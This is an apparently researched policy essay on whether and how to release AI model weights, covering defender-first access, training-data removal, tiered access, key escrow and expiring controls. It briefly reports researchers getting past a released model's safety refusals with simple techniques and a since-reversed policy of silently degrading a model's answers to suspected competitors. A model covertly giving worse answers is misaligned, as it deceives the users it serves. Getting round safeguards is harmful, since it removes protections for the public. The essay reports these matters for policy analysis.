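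If the planner can't withdraw the technology, the possibility of learning makes an optimist more cautious and may persuade a pessimist to try it on a small scale. Model weights are hard to withdraw once published and hard to release on a small scale, so the argument for a small trial does little to support publishing them.

### What an adaptive speed limit means

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both over time and from wider use. Some side effects may become visible only when enough people have used a technology for long enough, so neither a long wait nor a rapid launch would reveal them. Their speed limit caps the technology's scale in each period at the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself and knew only what it knows at that point.

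Take the same gains and losses, a 20% chance of danger, and a technology whose scale nobody can reduce. Suppose that use at a tenth of full scale for one year is enough to reveal the truth. Full use from the start is worth 2 a year on average, or 4 over two years. Starting at a tenth is worth 0.2 in the first year. In the second year the regulator allows full use if the technology is safe, which gains 10, and otherwise keeps it at a tenth, which loses 3. The total is

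0.2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.6.

So the speed limit is a tenth in the first year, then either everything or no further growth.

A company that bore only half of the harm would prefer full use at once, but the limit prevents this. Society also benefits if the company privately knows of a danger and stays below the limit because of it. In this model the company is always more willing to take risks than society is, so any reason that leads the company to slow down would also be sufficient for society.

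The regulator can also keep to this speed limit without promising anything in advance. The limit already changes with the evidence, so good news gives the regulator no reason to break it. If it had instead announced a three-year ban and good news arrived after one year, it would want to lift the ban, and a company that expected this could plan around it.

Other policies can offer the same worst-case guarantee but fail this test. For example, a regulator could pay a company to expand up to the limit, but would later want to cancel the payments so that a company with private doubts would stop earlier. The proof that only the speed limit passes requires the technology to have a finite number of possible scales.

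### Which results hold up, and which inputs people could measure

Commey's result about access time is the most robust. It holds at any discount rate, and even if discovery rates change over time, provided that at every date adversaries are more likely than defenders to have a substitute. The finding that finishing first matters is nearly as robust. Landolt and colleagues use very different methods from Commey but also find that early access protects people only if defenders turn it into working fixes in time.

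The rankings of policies are much less secure. Control does badly under one set of assumed ranges and well under another, and the recommendation can change from delay to acceleration if people learn from using AI rather than from the passage of time. The value of delay also depends on what people do with the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how far development falls behind. In the main scenario, the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

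Better records would help with some of the other unknowns.

| Input | How to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' wait for a substitute | Test new open models and investigate thefts and resold access | The frontier gap, which covers only one route |
| Defenders' time from access to protection | Follow early recipients until users have installed their fixes | An average of about 63 days to repair known flaws in the software sector |
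| Effect of safeguards | Count the attackers they deter and the legitimate work they block | A few incidents, such as the refusals during the Hugging Face investigation |
| Harm done and prevented by the same ability | Compare attacks and repairs after similar releases | No usable estimate |
| Charge for irreversible losses | No direct way before the loss happens | Judgement |

The frontier gap is a poor measure of how long an individual group must wait. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its open model Kimi K3, so a state could use it months before a small hospital could. Commey finds that, in the baseline case, giving defenders access first for a period is better than immediate release if defenders need longer than adversaries to put a published model to use.

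### A planner who cannot be removed

All of these models leave out the possibility that whoever restricts release becomes entrenched. Commey's model can include the expected loss from entrenchment in its charge on control, but it still assumes that the laboratory will publish on the announced date. Landolt and colleagues make the same assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, ask what a planner acting in society's interests should do. In Gans's model, the regulator commits to its rule in advance, and the rival that makes delay dangerous is represented only by a deadline.

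The speed limit comes closest to dealing with the problem because it does not depend on a promise. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof assumes that the regulator wants what society wants, and doesn't show that anyone could remove a regulator who doesn't.

In the two-year example, suppose that with probability k the regulator becomes entrenched during the first year and never raises the limit, even after good news. Society then gains 1 instead of 10 in the second year if the technology is safe, so the speed limit is worth 7.6 − 7.2k. It remains better than no limit, which is worth 4, until k reaches 50%. If entrenchment also causes 30 in other harm, the speed limit is worth 7.6 − 37.2k and the break-even point falls to about 10%. Both break-even points again assume that having no limit would prevent entrenchment entirely.

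A more realistic model would let k grow the longer the restriction lasts. It would also have to drop the assumption that the regulator reports the evidence honestly. The limit rises only when the regulator accepts that the technology is safer than it feared, and a regulator that benefits from control can keep finding reasons to doubt that.

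## Releasing weights because it cannot be undone

A regulator who benefits from control can keep an unpublished model closed indefinitely, but cannot take back one that people have already downloaded. Some supporters of open release see this permanence as the main reason to publish, because they want to prevent control of AI from becoming irreversible. If a developer releases a capable model today, no later chief executive, owner or government can take it away from people who have copies.

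### How giving up a choice can help

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why people sometimes gain by making their own choices irreversible. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

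The seller could still offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling suggests that bets with many people would make this too expensive. Published weights have the same advantage, because anyone who wanted to withdraw Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen would have to deal with everyone who holds a copy. By August 2025, developers had shared about 300,000 modified versions of those two model families, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

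Commitments also make promises believable. Schelling points out that the law gives companies a "right" to be sued, which helps them borrow, because few people would lend money to a company that no court could hold to its word. A closed developer can promise its customers privacy and continued access, but AI Frontiers calls these promises "parchment guarantees" because customers have to trust the developer to keep them. Customers who run an open model on their own machines don't need those promises.

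Companies sometimes create competition for themselves for this reason. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) studies a monopolist whose customers must spend money before they can use its product. Suppose a hospital must spend 60 to adapt its systems to an AI model, which is then worth 100 to the hospital and costs 10 to supply. Once the hospital has spent the 60, the developer can charge up to 100. A hospital that foresees this won't adopt the model, and the developer earns nothing. If rivals could also supply the model, competition would push the later price down to about 10. The hospital would gain 100 − 10 − 60 = 30, and the developer could charge up to 30 for early access.

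These numbers are illustrative. Farrell and Gallini find that the commitment raises the monopolist's profit when setup costs are large. When setup costs are small, the monopolist can usually earn as much without the commitment, presumably because an introductory discount can cover those costs.

Niculescu, Wu and Xu (2017) describe a company that opens its core technology to competitors as making a similar commitment. The early web is an example. In 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some users for Gopher, a system for finding documents that was then more popular than the web. A few weeks later CERN, where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, gave up its rights to the web's basic software. Developers could then build on it without worrying that CERN would charge them later, and Gopher soon declined. The web had other advantages, such as pages that mixed text and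 pictures, so the commitment was probably only part of the reason.

### The argument in AI since 2023

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023), co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument against proposals to license the development of advanced models. Howard argues that anyone with a full model has far more power than someone limited to a restricted service, because they can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next model. Licensing would reserve this power for a few companies, and ambitious or unscrupulous people would then buy, bribe or steal their way in. Howard warns that the effects of such rules may be "impossible to undo", and prefers rules on how people use AI.

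This is mainly an argument against an irreversible law. Howard also wants society to keep its options open, but publishing a model removes the option of withdrawing it. He argued for patience partly by citing a forecast that gave transformative artificial general intelligence less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That reason is weaker now, because AI has since advanced much faster than the forecast would suggest.

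In June 2026 Howard proposed a more direct remedy for unequal power, in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. He argued that if a leading laboratory says AI research should slow down, it should stop using its own best model for that research and give everyone else access to the model. He added that he didn't want a slowdown himself.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft organised in July, applies the argument to customers. It says that organisations investing in AI want to know they won't become "locked into a single provider". Farrell and Gallini's hospital has the same worry. But the letter also lists permanence among the risks of release, conceding that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

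Many of the signatories would profit from free models. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel sell chips to run them on, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would otherwise pay for closed models. OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their own best models closed. They could do so because a company can go back on a signature without penalty, unlike a release or Schelling's bet.

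Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the letter, but his position is more cautious. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons and rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where independent scientists could use the most capable models and enough computing power to compete. He cites the internet as a precedent, saying it stayed open because particular people made particular decisions at critical moments.

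Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, is most concerned with dissidents. In the Journal of Democracy, he points out that closed services usually require a credit card and that their providers can read users' requests and hand them to governments. He has helped activists use AI assistants to build tools for organising protests and supporting prisoners' families. These projects are good evidence that AI is useful to activists, but he doesn't say how many ran on open models. He also concedes that running AI locally is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone can't yet power the assistants activists need.

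### Whether a release binds the next model

Publishing one model doesn't oblige a developer to publish its successor. The same was true of Intel's chips in the 1980s. Customers assumed that AMD, a rival with a ten-year technology exchange agreement with Intel, would also supply Intel's new 386 processor. But *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages* (Slater, 1992) reports that Intel had privately decided not to accept the AMD designs that would have earned AMD the 386. An internal note warned that openly being the only supplier would limit the market for the chip, and recommended a "second-source, business as usual posture".

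An arbitrator found that Intel had acted in bad faith. He awarded AMD only $15 million of the $2.2 billion it wanted, and that was for failures over other products. He also gave AMD the right to sell its own reverse-engineered 386, but not the next chip, the 486. The award came in 1992, seven years after Intel had launched the 386.

Meta's record with AI models is similar, though Meta broke no contract. The company published its Llama models for years and once called open source a way to "control our own destiny". By August 2025, AI Frontiers reports, it had delayed its largest open model and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model (Bloomberg, *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group*, 2026). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would later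 include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer. The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay warning against letting a few companies or governments control superintelligence (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Three weeks later, Meta wouldn't say whether it would open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In mid-October it released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert called the strongest American open model by quite some margin (2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*).

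Meta retreated from open release and then partly returned to it. Throughout, people could run the Llama models they had downloaded, but they could not know whether they would get anything better.

Research on developers' incentives suggests that they are least likely to release weights when they have a large lead, which is when release would matter most because they are best placed to become monopolies. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared major models on a benchmark scored out of 100. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best existing open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release its weights. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to do so than other businesses, perhaps because they can use outsiders' improvements in many products. The link between a model's lead and its release is a correlation in data from before 2025,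 but it is plausible that developers with a big lead release less because they have more to sell and less to learn from outsiders.

Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the immediate benefits of openness are less than half its immediate costs. They conclude that developers publish mainly because other people's work on a model helps them improve the next one and win more users later. If that is right, a developer may stop publishing once it has won those users.

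Releasing a model's weights also costs the developer much less after the first few months. In a passage quoted in Willison's *Quoting Dean W. Ball*, Ball notes that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in that period, before competitors catch up. OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS in August 2025 partly because the model was behind the frontier, and released the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later.

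### How the protection ages

Obsolescence limits how long a released model protects people, as well as how long it is dangerous. A model too weak to help attackers against up-to-date defences may also be too weak to help citizens or small companies against whoever has the newest models.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, which gives a rough idea of how fast a published model could fall behind. If a developer publishes a model equal to the best closed one and the trend continues, the best closed model will manage tasks about 4.5 times as long after one year and 21 times as long after two. The published model will still do everything it did on the first day, and other people may improve it, but it will put much less pressure on the leader's prices.

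The danger from a released model and the protection it offers against monopoly can also fade at different speeds. A model that helps with biological weapons might stop being a useful check on monopoly within two years but remain dangerous for another ten, because biological defences take so long to build. For software attacks on well-maintained systems, the danger might fade sooner than the protection.

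Lasting protection therefore requires a long series of releases. If there is a 90% chance each year that somebody publishes a model close to the frontier, the chance of ten such years in a row is 0.9^10, or 35%. The 90% is illustrative, and one missed year would not necessarily end the protection, but a ban or a merger that caused one missed year could easily cause several. The supply of open models may also depend on a few people. According to Gladstein, when Jensen Huang resigned as head of NVIDIA, before returning to the job, industry insiders feared that American support for open weights would dwindle.

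### Power that does not come from weights

Releasing weights does not affect a company's control of its data, customers or chips. Anyone could use the early web's protocols, yet Google still came to dominate search. The July letter's signatories seem to recognise part of this problem, since they also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

Hrant Kostanyan writes in a World Economic Forum article that three providers account for 88% of American enterprises' API use. He credits the estimate to Menlo Ventures, an investment firm. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, one of the three, and gains if Anthropic looks like a market leader. So neither Menlo nor Kostanyan's employer, Reflection, has a reason to prefer a lower figure.

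The 88% also covers only one country and dates from 2025. Because it counts only API use, it leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines and so have the independence that open weights are meant to provide. The share of all AI use is therefore probably lower.

Even if the figure is accurate, it counts against release as a remedy as much as for it. Capable open models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were already available in 2025, yet most of the paid market still went to three companies. Those models may have kept prices down by giving customers an alternative, but market shares don't measure this. Distribution may also be becoming more concentrated. According to Gladstein, NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips that AI runs on, has acquired Hugging Face.

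### The capability that remains

Releasing a model's weights guarantees people with a copy and suitable hardware a minimum level of private capability that nobody can revoke. The best public model sets that minimum, so releasing a weaker one adds almost nothing to it. The minimum can't fall while people keep their copies, even if every developer stops publishing.

Releasing weights irreversibly would matter most early in an attempt to entrench power, when a ruler can control companies but still depends on people's cooperation. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can cut off a hosted model with one letter. Journalists and opposition parties with their own copies of a model could keep analysing leaked documents, checking election results and planning protests, even during an internet shutdown.

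People with copies of the weights would still need hardware that the police had not taken. In 1983 Romania's government made people register their typewriters with the police and provide samples of the type, so that investigators could trace leaflets. A modern ruler could license powerful computers in a similar way. Private AI would also help less against a ruler whose machines had replaced soldiers and workers, because persuading people to refuse orders would have little effect.

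Even a small effect from private AI could be valuable if control would otherwise be permanent. Suppose an entrenched ruler does 1 unit of harm a year, and private AI adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of removing the ruler. At a discount rate of 2%, raising that chance from 2.5% to 3% lowers the total harm from 22.2 units to 20. Raising it from zero to 0.5% lowers the total from 50 to 40, a gain more than four times as large. But if there is only a 5% chance that such a ruler emerges, even the larger gain is worth just 0.5 units in advance, about a quarter of the harm from misuse that does 1 unit a year for two years.

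The half-point is also a guess, and a generous one if the ruler has much better AI. The case for a permanent minimum is strongest when the threat is permanent control, but a ruler who could stay in power forever would probably have AI that made today's open models almost useless.

### Rulers can use open models too

Released weights cannot be recalled, which protects rulers as well as dissidents. OpenAI could ban the accounts it linked to Chinese surveillance work, but Meta could not switch off the copy of Llama that investigators believed the surveillance tool ran on. A government that fears sanctions and an activist who fears the police both have reason to want a copy that nobody can take away. The government probably has more chips than the activist, and it certainly has more data about its citizens.

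Advocates can reply that a powerful state would have AI anyway. China's companies build some of the best open models, so an American release gives the Chinese government little it lacks, while a dissident may have no other AI they can use privately. The reply is much weaker for a poorer autocracy that can't build a capable model and whose foreign suppliers might refuse to help. There, a release could give the secret police a tool they would otherwise lack. Nobody has measured whether dissidents or the police gain more in such countries, and the answer could change as models that run on an ordinary laptop improve.

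### Binding people who did not agree

Konwinski describes a policy that let Anthropic silently degrade its model's answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems. The company reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski mainly objects that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make". The same objection applies to a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights. Schelling's house buyer risks his own $5,000, but the developer also takes away other people's chance to have the weights withdrawn.

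A single overly optimistic developer can make the decision to release weights for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a similar harmful model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

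Withholding a model, like releasing it, affects people who never agreed to the decision, because they have to depend on whoever keeps the model. But any rival with a similar model can undo that decision by releasing its own, whereas a release is permanent. If a developer is so far ahead that it has no such rival, its refusal to release decides the matter for everyone else, and the objection about consent applies nearly as strongly as it does to a release.

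Constitutions bind future majorities too, to protect them from rulers who would take away their choices. But a constitution usually needs broad approval, and later generations can amend it. A company's board can publish weights without asking anyone, and no later vote can recall them.

Using release as a commitment also gives the other side a reason to act first. Schelling warns that both parties to a negotiation can bind themselves before either learns what the other has done, leaving them stuck with a result neither wanted. If developers hurry to publish before a ban, and officials hurry to impose one before the next release, a country could end up with both a dangerous model in circulation and a government that has taken emergency powers over AI.

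## Choosing steps that commit to neither mistake

Developers and governments can take steps between publishing a model today and keeping it closed for good. The table gives short answers to two questions that help in judging seven such steps: can anyone still release the model later, and can anyone still overrule the people who hold it?

| Step | Tried on AI models? | Can anyone still release the model later? | Can anyone overrule the holder? |
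|---|---|---|---|
| Short announced delay | Yes, by Z.ai | Yes | Hardly, but the delay is short |
| Defender-first access | Yes, by Anthropic | Yes | Only a government, or a rival that publishes a similar model |
| Removing dangerous training material | Yes, by Moonshot | A fuller version, yes, but the public one is out for good | No need, because users hold the weights |
| Tiers based on tests | In part, by individual companies | Yes | Only if an outside body assigns the tiers |
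| Release on a fixed date unless someone shows a danger | No, only proposed | Yes | Yes, if the developer does not judge the danger |
| Weights in escrow | No, only proposed | Yes, even if the developer refuses | Yes, if enough key-holders agree |
| Controls that expire | Only in other fields | Yes | Yes, if an independent body decides on renewal |

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Selected security partners used the model before Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Baptista and Chen, in Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

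The delay kept the weights from the public for two weeks. It gave Z.ai very little extra power, since the company had said roughly when the delay would end. But two weeks also gives defenders very little time. Software companies take about 63 days on average to repair a known flaw, so at a constant rate they would repair only about a fifth of their known flaws in two weeks.

Z.ai also used the time to strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and Fasano and colleagues usually got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques.

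Some of the danger was public before the delay began. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 in June, and according to the company's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model and all the improvement came from further training. Both have 753 billion parameters. At about the same time, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

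KIberblick, a German technology site, observes that outsiders cannot judge what the two-week delay achieved. They could if Z.ai published results from the same safety tests run before and after it. The main independent tests came too late to affect the release. CAISI and Anthropic published theirs in September, and Irregular reported in late October that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A short delay would be more useful if outside testers got the model on the first day and published their results before the delay ended.

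### What defenders did with Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a longer head start. From 7 April 2026, a dozen large partners could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members, and notes that the group excluded Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

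The defenders found flaws much faster than anyone repaired them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes Anthropic's figures for 22 May. By then, the company had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%. By early November, its public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 repairs. Anthropic had already acknowledged the problem in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), which said that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws.

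These figures probably make Glasswing look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out any flaws Microsoft or Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. VulnCheck also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Such entries usually appear around the time of a repair, so the ledger may have missed some repairs.

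People also disagree about the quality of the findings. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of the more serious ones and judged over 90% to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Both judgments can be right, because a report can describe a real bug that does not endanger anyone, though volunteers still have to read it.

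The head start lasted 143 days, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3. That fits the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured in July, and a similar programme should probably not count on much longer. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* credits Glasswing with providing extra time, but notes that securing critical infrastructure may take years. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that keeping a flaw secret until everyone has the fix works less well now that AI agents can turn public clues into attacks.

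Glasswing gave its members access to a model that other defenders could not use. Saxe argued in June that the restrictions kept the best model from most defenders just as attackers were getting open models nearly as good. Several members were already among the world's most powerful companies, and smaller competitors had to wait. Z.ai's release ended the members' advantage, but nothing in Glasswing's design guaranteed that it would end.

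The clearest sign of success or failure would be the share of important systems that had installed repairs by the time a comparable open model appeared. The ledger doesn't measure this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. It is reasonable to keep unrepaired flaws confidential, but members could publish monthly totals without helping attackers.

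### Removing dangerous material from training

Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. The released model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three new simulated networks.

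Hacking may be an especially hard skill to remove, because a model that understands programs well can often work out how to break them. People can also train the skill back in. Further training by Z.ai raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

Biology may suit this method better, since dangerous knowledge about viruses is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed such material from the training data of small models. The models' other abilities did not suffer, and their dangerous knowledge stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and larger models might infer some of what was removed.

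However, defenders lose the same knowledge, and a vaccine researcher may need the papers that the developer left out. Because this step also releases the model, testers should first check whether the removal worked, by training the model on the missing material and recording how much money and time it takes to restore the skill.

### Sorting models into tiers by what tests find

A developer could also publish weaker models and restrict stronger ones. Several companies have rules of this kind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them as if-then commitments. A model that crosses a lower threshold might go only to verified users, and one that crosses a higher threshold might not go to the public. It is still largely unknown whether companies would keep these commitments under pressure.

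*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access for every developer's models. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Users of research models would have to provide more identification as the models became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, which would not be available for public download. Assessors would consider a model's abilities, autonomy, field of use, purpose and demonstrated safety. They would assign the model to the highest tier that any of these indicated, so a developer couldn't avoid restrictions by calling a powerful model educational.

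Users in the upper tiers would give up privacy as well as convenience, because the operator would record who they were and what they did. An opposition newspaper would object to this, though a bank might not. A model's tier also depends on who assigns it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. *MAIAM* recommends that an independent body assign the tiers, which would also make it harder for a company to use safety as an excuse for keeping a profitable model to itself.

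A model's abilities only partly determine who can do harm with it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it usable. For example, anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least $200,000 worth of chips. Zhang therefore recommends that testers specify in advance what kind of attacker they are assuming, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that is of little use to a lone beginner may be very useful to a criminal group with a year to work on it.

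The tiers have failed if further training by other people gives an open-tier model abilities that belong in the restricted tier. Assessors could check for this by retesting the most popular modified versions every few months. They can't take back a model they wrongly put in the open tier, but they can correct the thresholds for the next one.

### Releasing on a fixed date unless someone shows a danger

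Under a scheduled release, a developer would announce that it will publish a model's weights on a set date unless someone shows a danger that fits a description written in advance. This reverses the usual default, in which a model stays closed until someone decides to release it.

The best argument for this is the limits of testing. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A rule that requires proof of safety could therefore keep a model closed forever, while a rule that requires proof of danger can lead to either releasing the model or keeping it closed.

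The same limits are also the best argument against the rule, because some dangerous models will pass. Suppose again that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, that releasing a safe one gains 10, and that a test misses half of all dangerous models but never fails a safe one. Out of 100 models, 80 safe and 10 dangerous ones pass. Releasing all 90 gains 800 and loses 10 times the harm of a dangerous release, so the rule is worthwhile as long as that harm is below 80. The harm from many kinds of fraud and some kinds of hacking may well be below 80, but the harm from a pandemic would be above it.

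Security researchers have used deadlines like this for years. Google's Project Zero generally gives a software company 90 days to repair a flaw, then publishes the details even if the company has done nothing. The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced, makes a program open source on a stated date no more than four years after publication. Users already have the code, so the company can't prevent the change by withholding it. The developer of a closed model could miss its date, but if it did so without publishing evidence of danger, outsiders would know that the promise had failed.

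### Dividing the keys among several holders

Escrow would make it harder to break such a promise. The developer would encrypt a copy of the weights and divide the key among several holders, so that any three out of five, for example, could unlock the weights together. With the method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, two holders who combined their shares would learn nothing about the key. ICANN, which manages the internet's address system, already protects its most important key by requiring several people from different countries to take part in a ceremony. Using escrow to govern the release of powerful models is still only a proposal.

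Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of agreeing to a release that should not happen and a 10% chance of refusing one that should.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of a wrong release | Chance of wrongly blocking a release |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that the holders make mistakes independently. Five holders in one country could all receive the same government order, so at least three should be outside any one government's reach. The developer or its government also has to accept that foreigners could publish the model against its wishes, and few would agree to that for their best model.

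Another weakness of escrow is that the developer normally keeps a working copy. The holders can release the model if the developer refuses to, but they can't stop the developer from publishing it, selling it or using it to gain power. They also need to check that the encrypted file contains the promised model. They could do this every year by unlocking the file on an isolated machine and repeating some published tests, which would also reveal a lost key.

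### How temporary restrictions become permanent

Most of these steps can fail because whoever holds the model also judges whether it is safe to release, and almost always has some reason to say no. A company earns money from a closed model, and an intelligence agency gets abilities that its rivals lack. Even an honest official knows that people will blame him for a disaster after a release but will hardly notice a restriction that lasted three years too long. GPT-3's weights stayed closed for years without anyone having to decide to keep them closed forever, because nobody with the power to release them wanted to.

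A measure with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. After 1689, the English crown could not keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament authorized military discipline through the Mutiny Act, which usually lasted only a year, so for nearly two centuries the crown had to keep asking Parliament to renew it.

An expiry date limits a power much less if the holder can renew it. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than 45 years. The PATRIOT Act's expiring powers, by contrast, needed new votes in Congress to continue, and they eventually lapsed.

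If a restriction is no longer needed but has a chance q of renewal each year, it lasts an average of

q / (1 − q)

years too long. A holder who renews 95% of the time keeps it for another 19 years on average. An independent body that makes the same mistake 30% of the time keeps it for about five months. Both percentages are illustrative, but the difference is large enough to survive a good deal of error in them.

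Controls that expire have to be reviewed each year, and a necessary restriction might lapse because of a missed deadline or a political quarrel. The reviewing body also has to remain independent. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the federal oversight board that had found the bulk collection of phone records ineffective, which left the board without enough members to function. It would be safer if several institutions appointed the members for fixed terms, and if the restriction ended when the body couldn't meet. A body that renews every restriction without citing new evidence has probably stopped being independent.

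### A checklist applied to two models

A reviewer can examine a decision to release or restrict a model in seven steps.

1. Choose one harm and describe the people who might cause it. Compare what they could do with the model with what they could do using the open models available on a fixed date.
2. Have outsiders retrain the model before they measure its dangerous abilities, and publish the results.
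3. Estimate when attackers will have a substitute and how many targets defenders can protect by then.
4. List who would gain power if the model stayed closed, and who could overrule them.
5. Look for a way to restrict only the dangerous ability, or only for as long as defenders can use the time.
6. Before a restriction starts, write down when it ends, what evidence would extend it, and who decides. The holder should not be the one to decide.
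7. Choose a measurement that would show that the step had failed, and someone independent to publish it.

Suppose a frontier developer has a model with strong cyber skills and weak biological skills, and a comparable open model is likely within six months. A second model has weak cyber skills and strong biological skills. As a rough guess, protecting half the targets would take six months for well-maintained computer systems and ten years for biology.

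| | Strong cyber, weak biology | Strong biology, weak cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets protected after six months | 50% | 3% |
| Who needs the dangerous skill for defence | Nearly everyone who maintains software | Mostly specialised laboratories |
| What to do first | Give defenders access for up to six months | Publish a version without the dangerous biology, if retraining can't cheaply restore it |
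| What happens to the full model | Release on a fixed date | Vetted laboratories use it under a restriction that expires yearly |
| Sign of failure | Few installed repairs after three months | Outsiders restore the missing skill in the public version |

For the model with strong cyber skills, removing training material would probably achieve little and would weaken a tool that defenders need. The Glasswing figures suggest that 50% is optimistic for software that volunteers maintain, so the developer should include those volunteers from the start and pay for repairs as well as searches. If few repairs are in place after three months, the developer should spend more on them, because extending the restriction would help only until the open substitute arrived. An outside evaluator could postpone the release once, and only for a danger that fits the description written at the start.

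*MAIAM* would probably place both models in its top tier, but the second needs a different plan. Six months of early access would protect hardly anyone from a pandemic, and the possible harm is too large for a rule that allows the release of any model that passes a test. Most people who want independence from a few AI companies don't need help with viruses. A newspaper or a hospital could run the public version privately and lose almost nothing. If retraining restores the missing skill cheaply, the developer should offer the model only through a monitored service.

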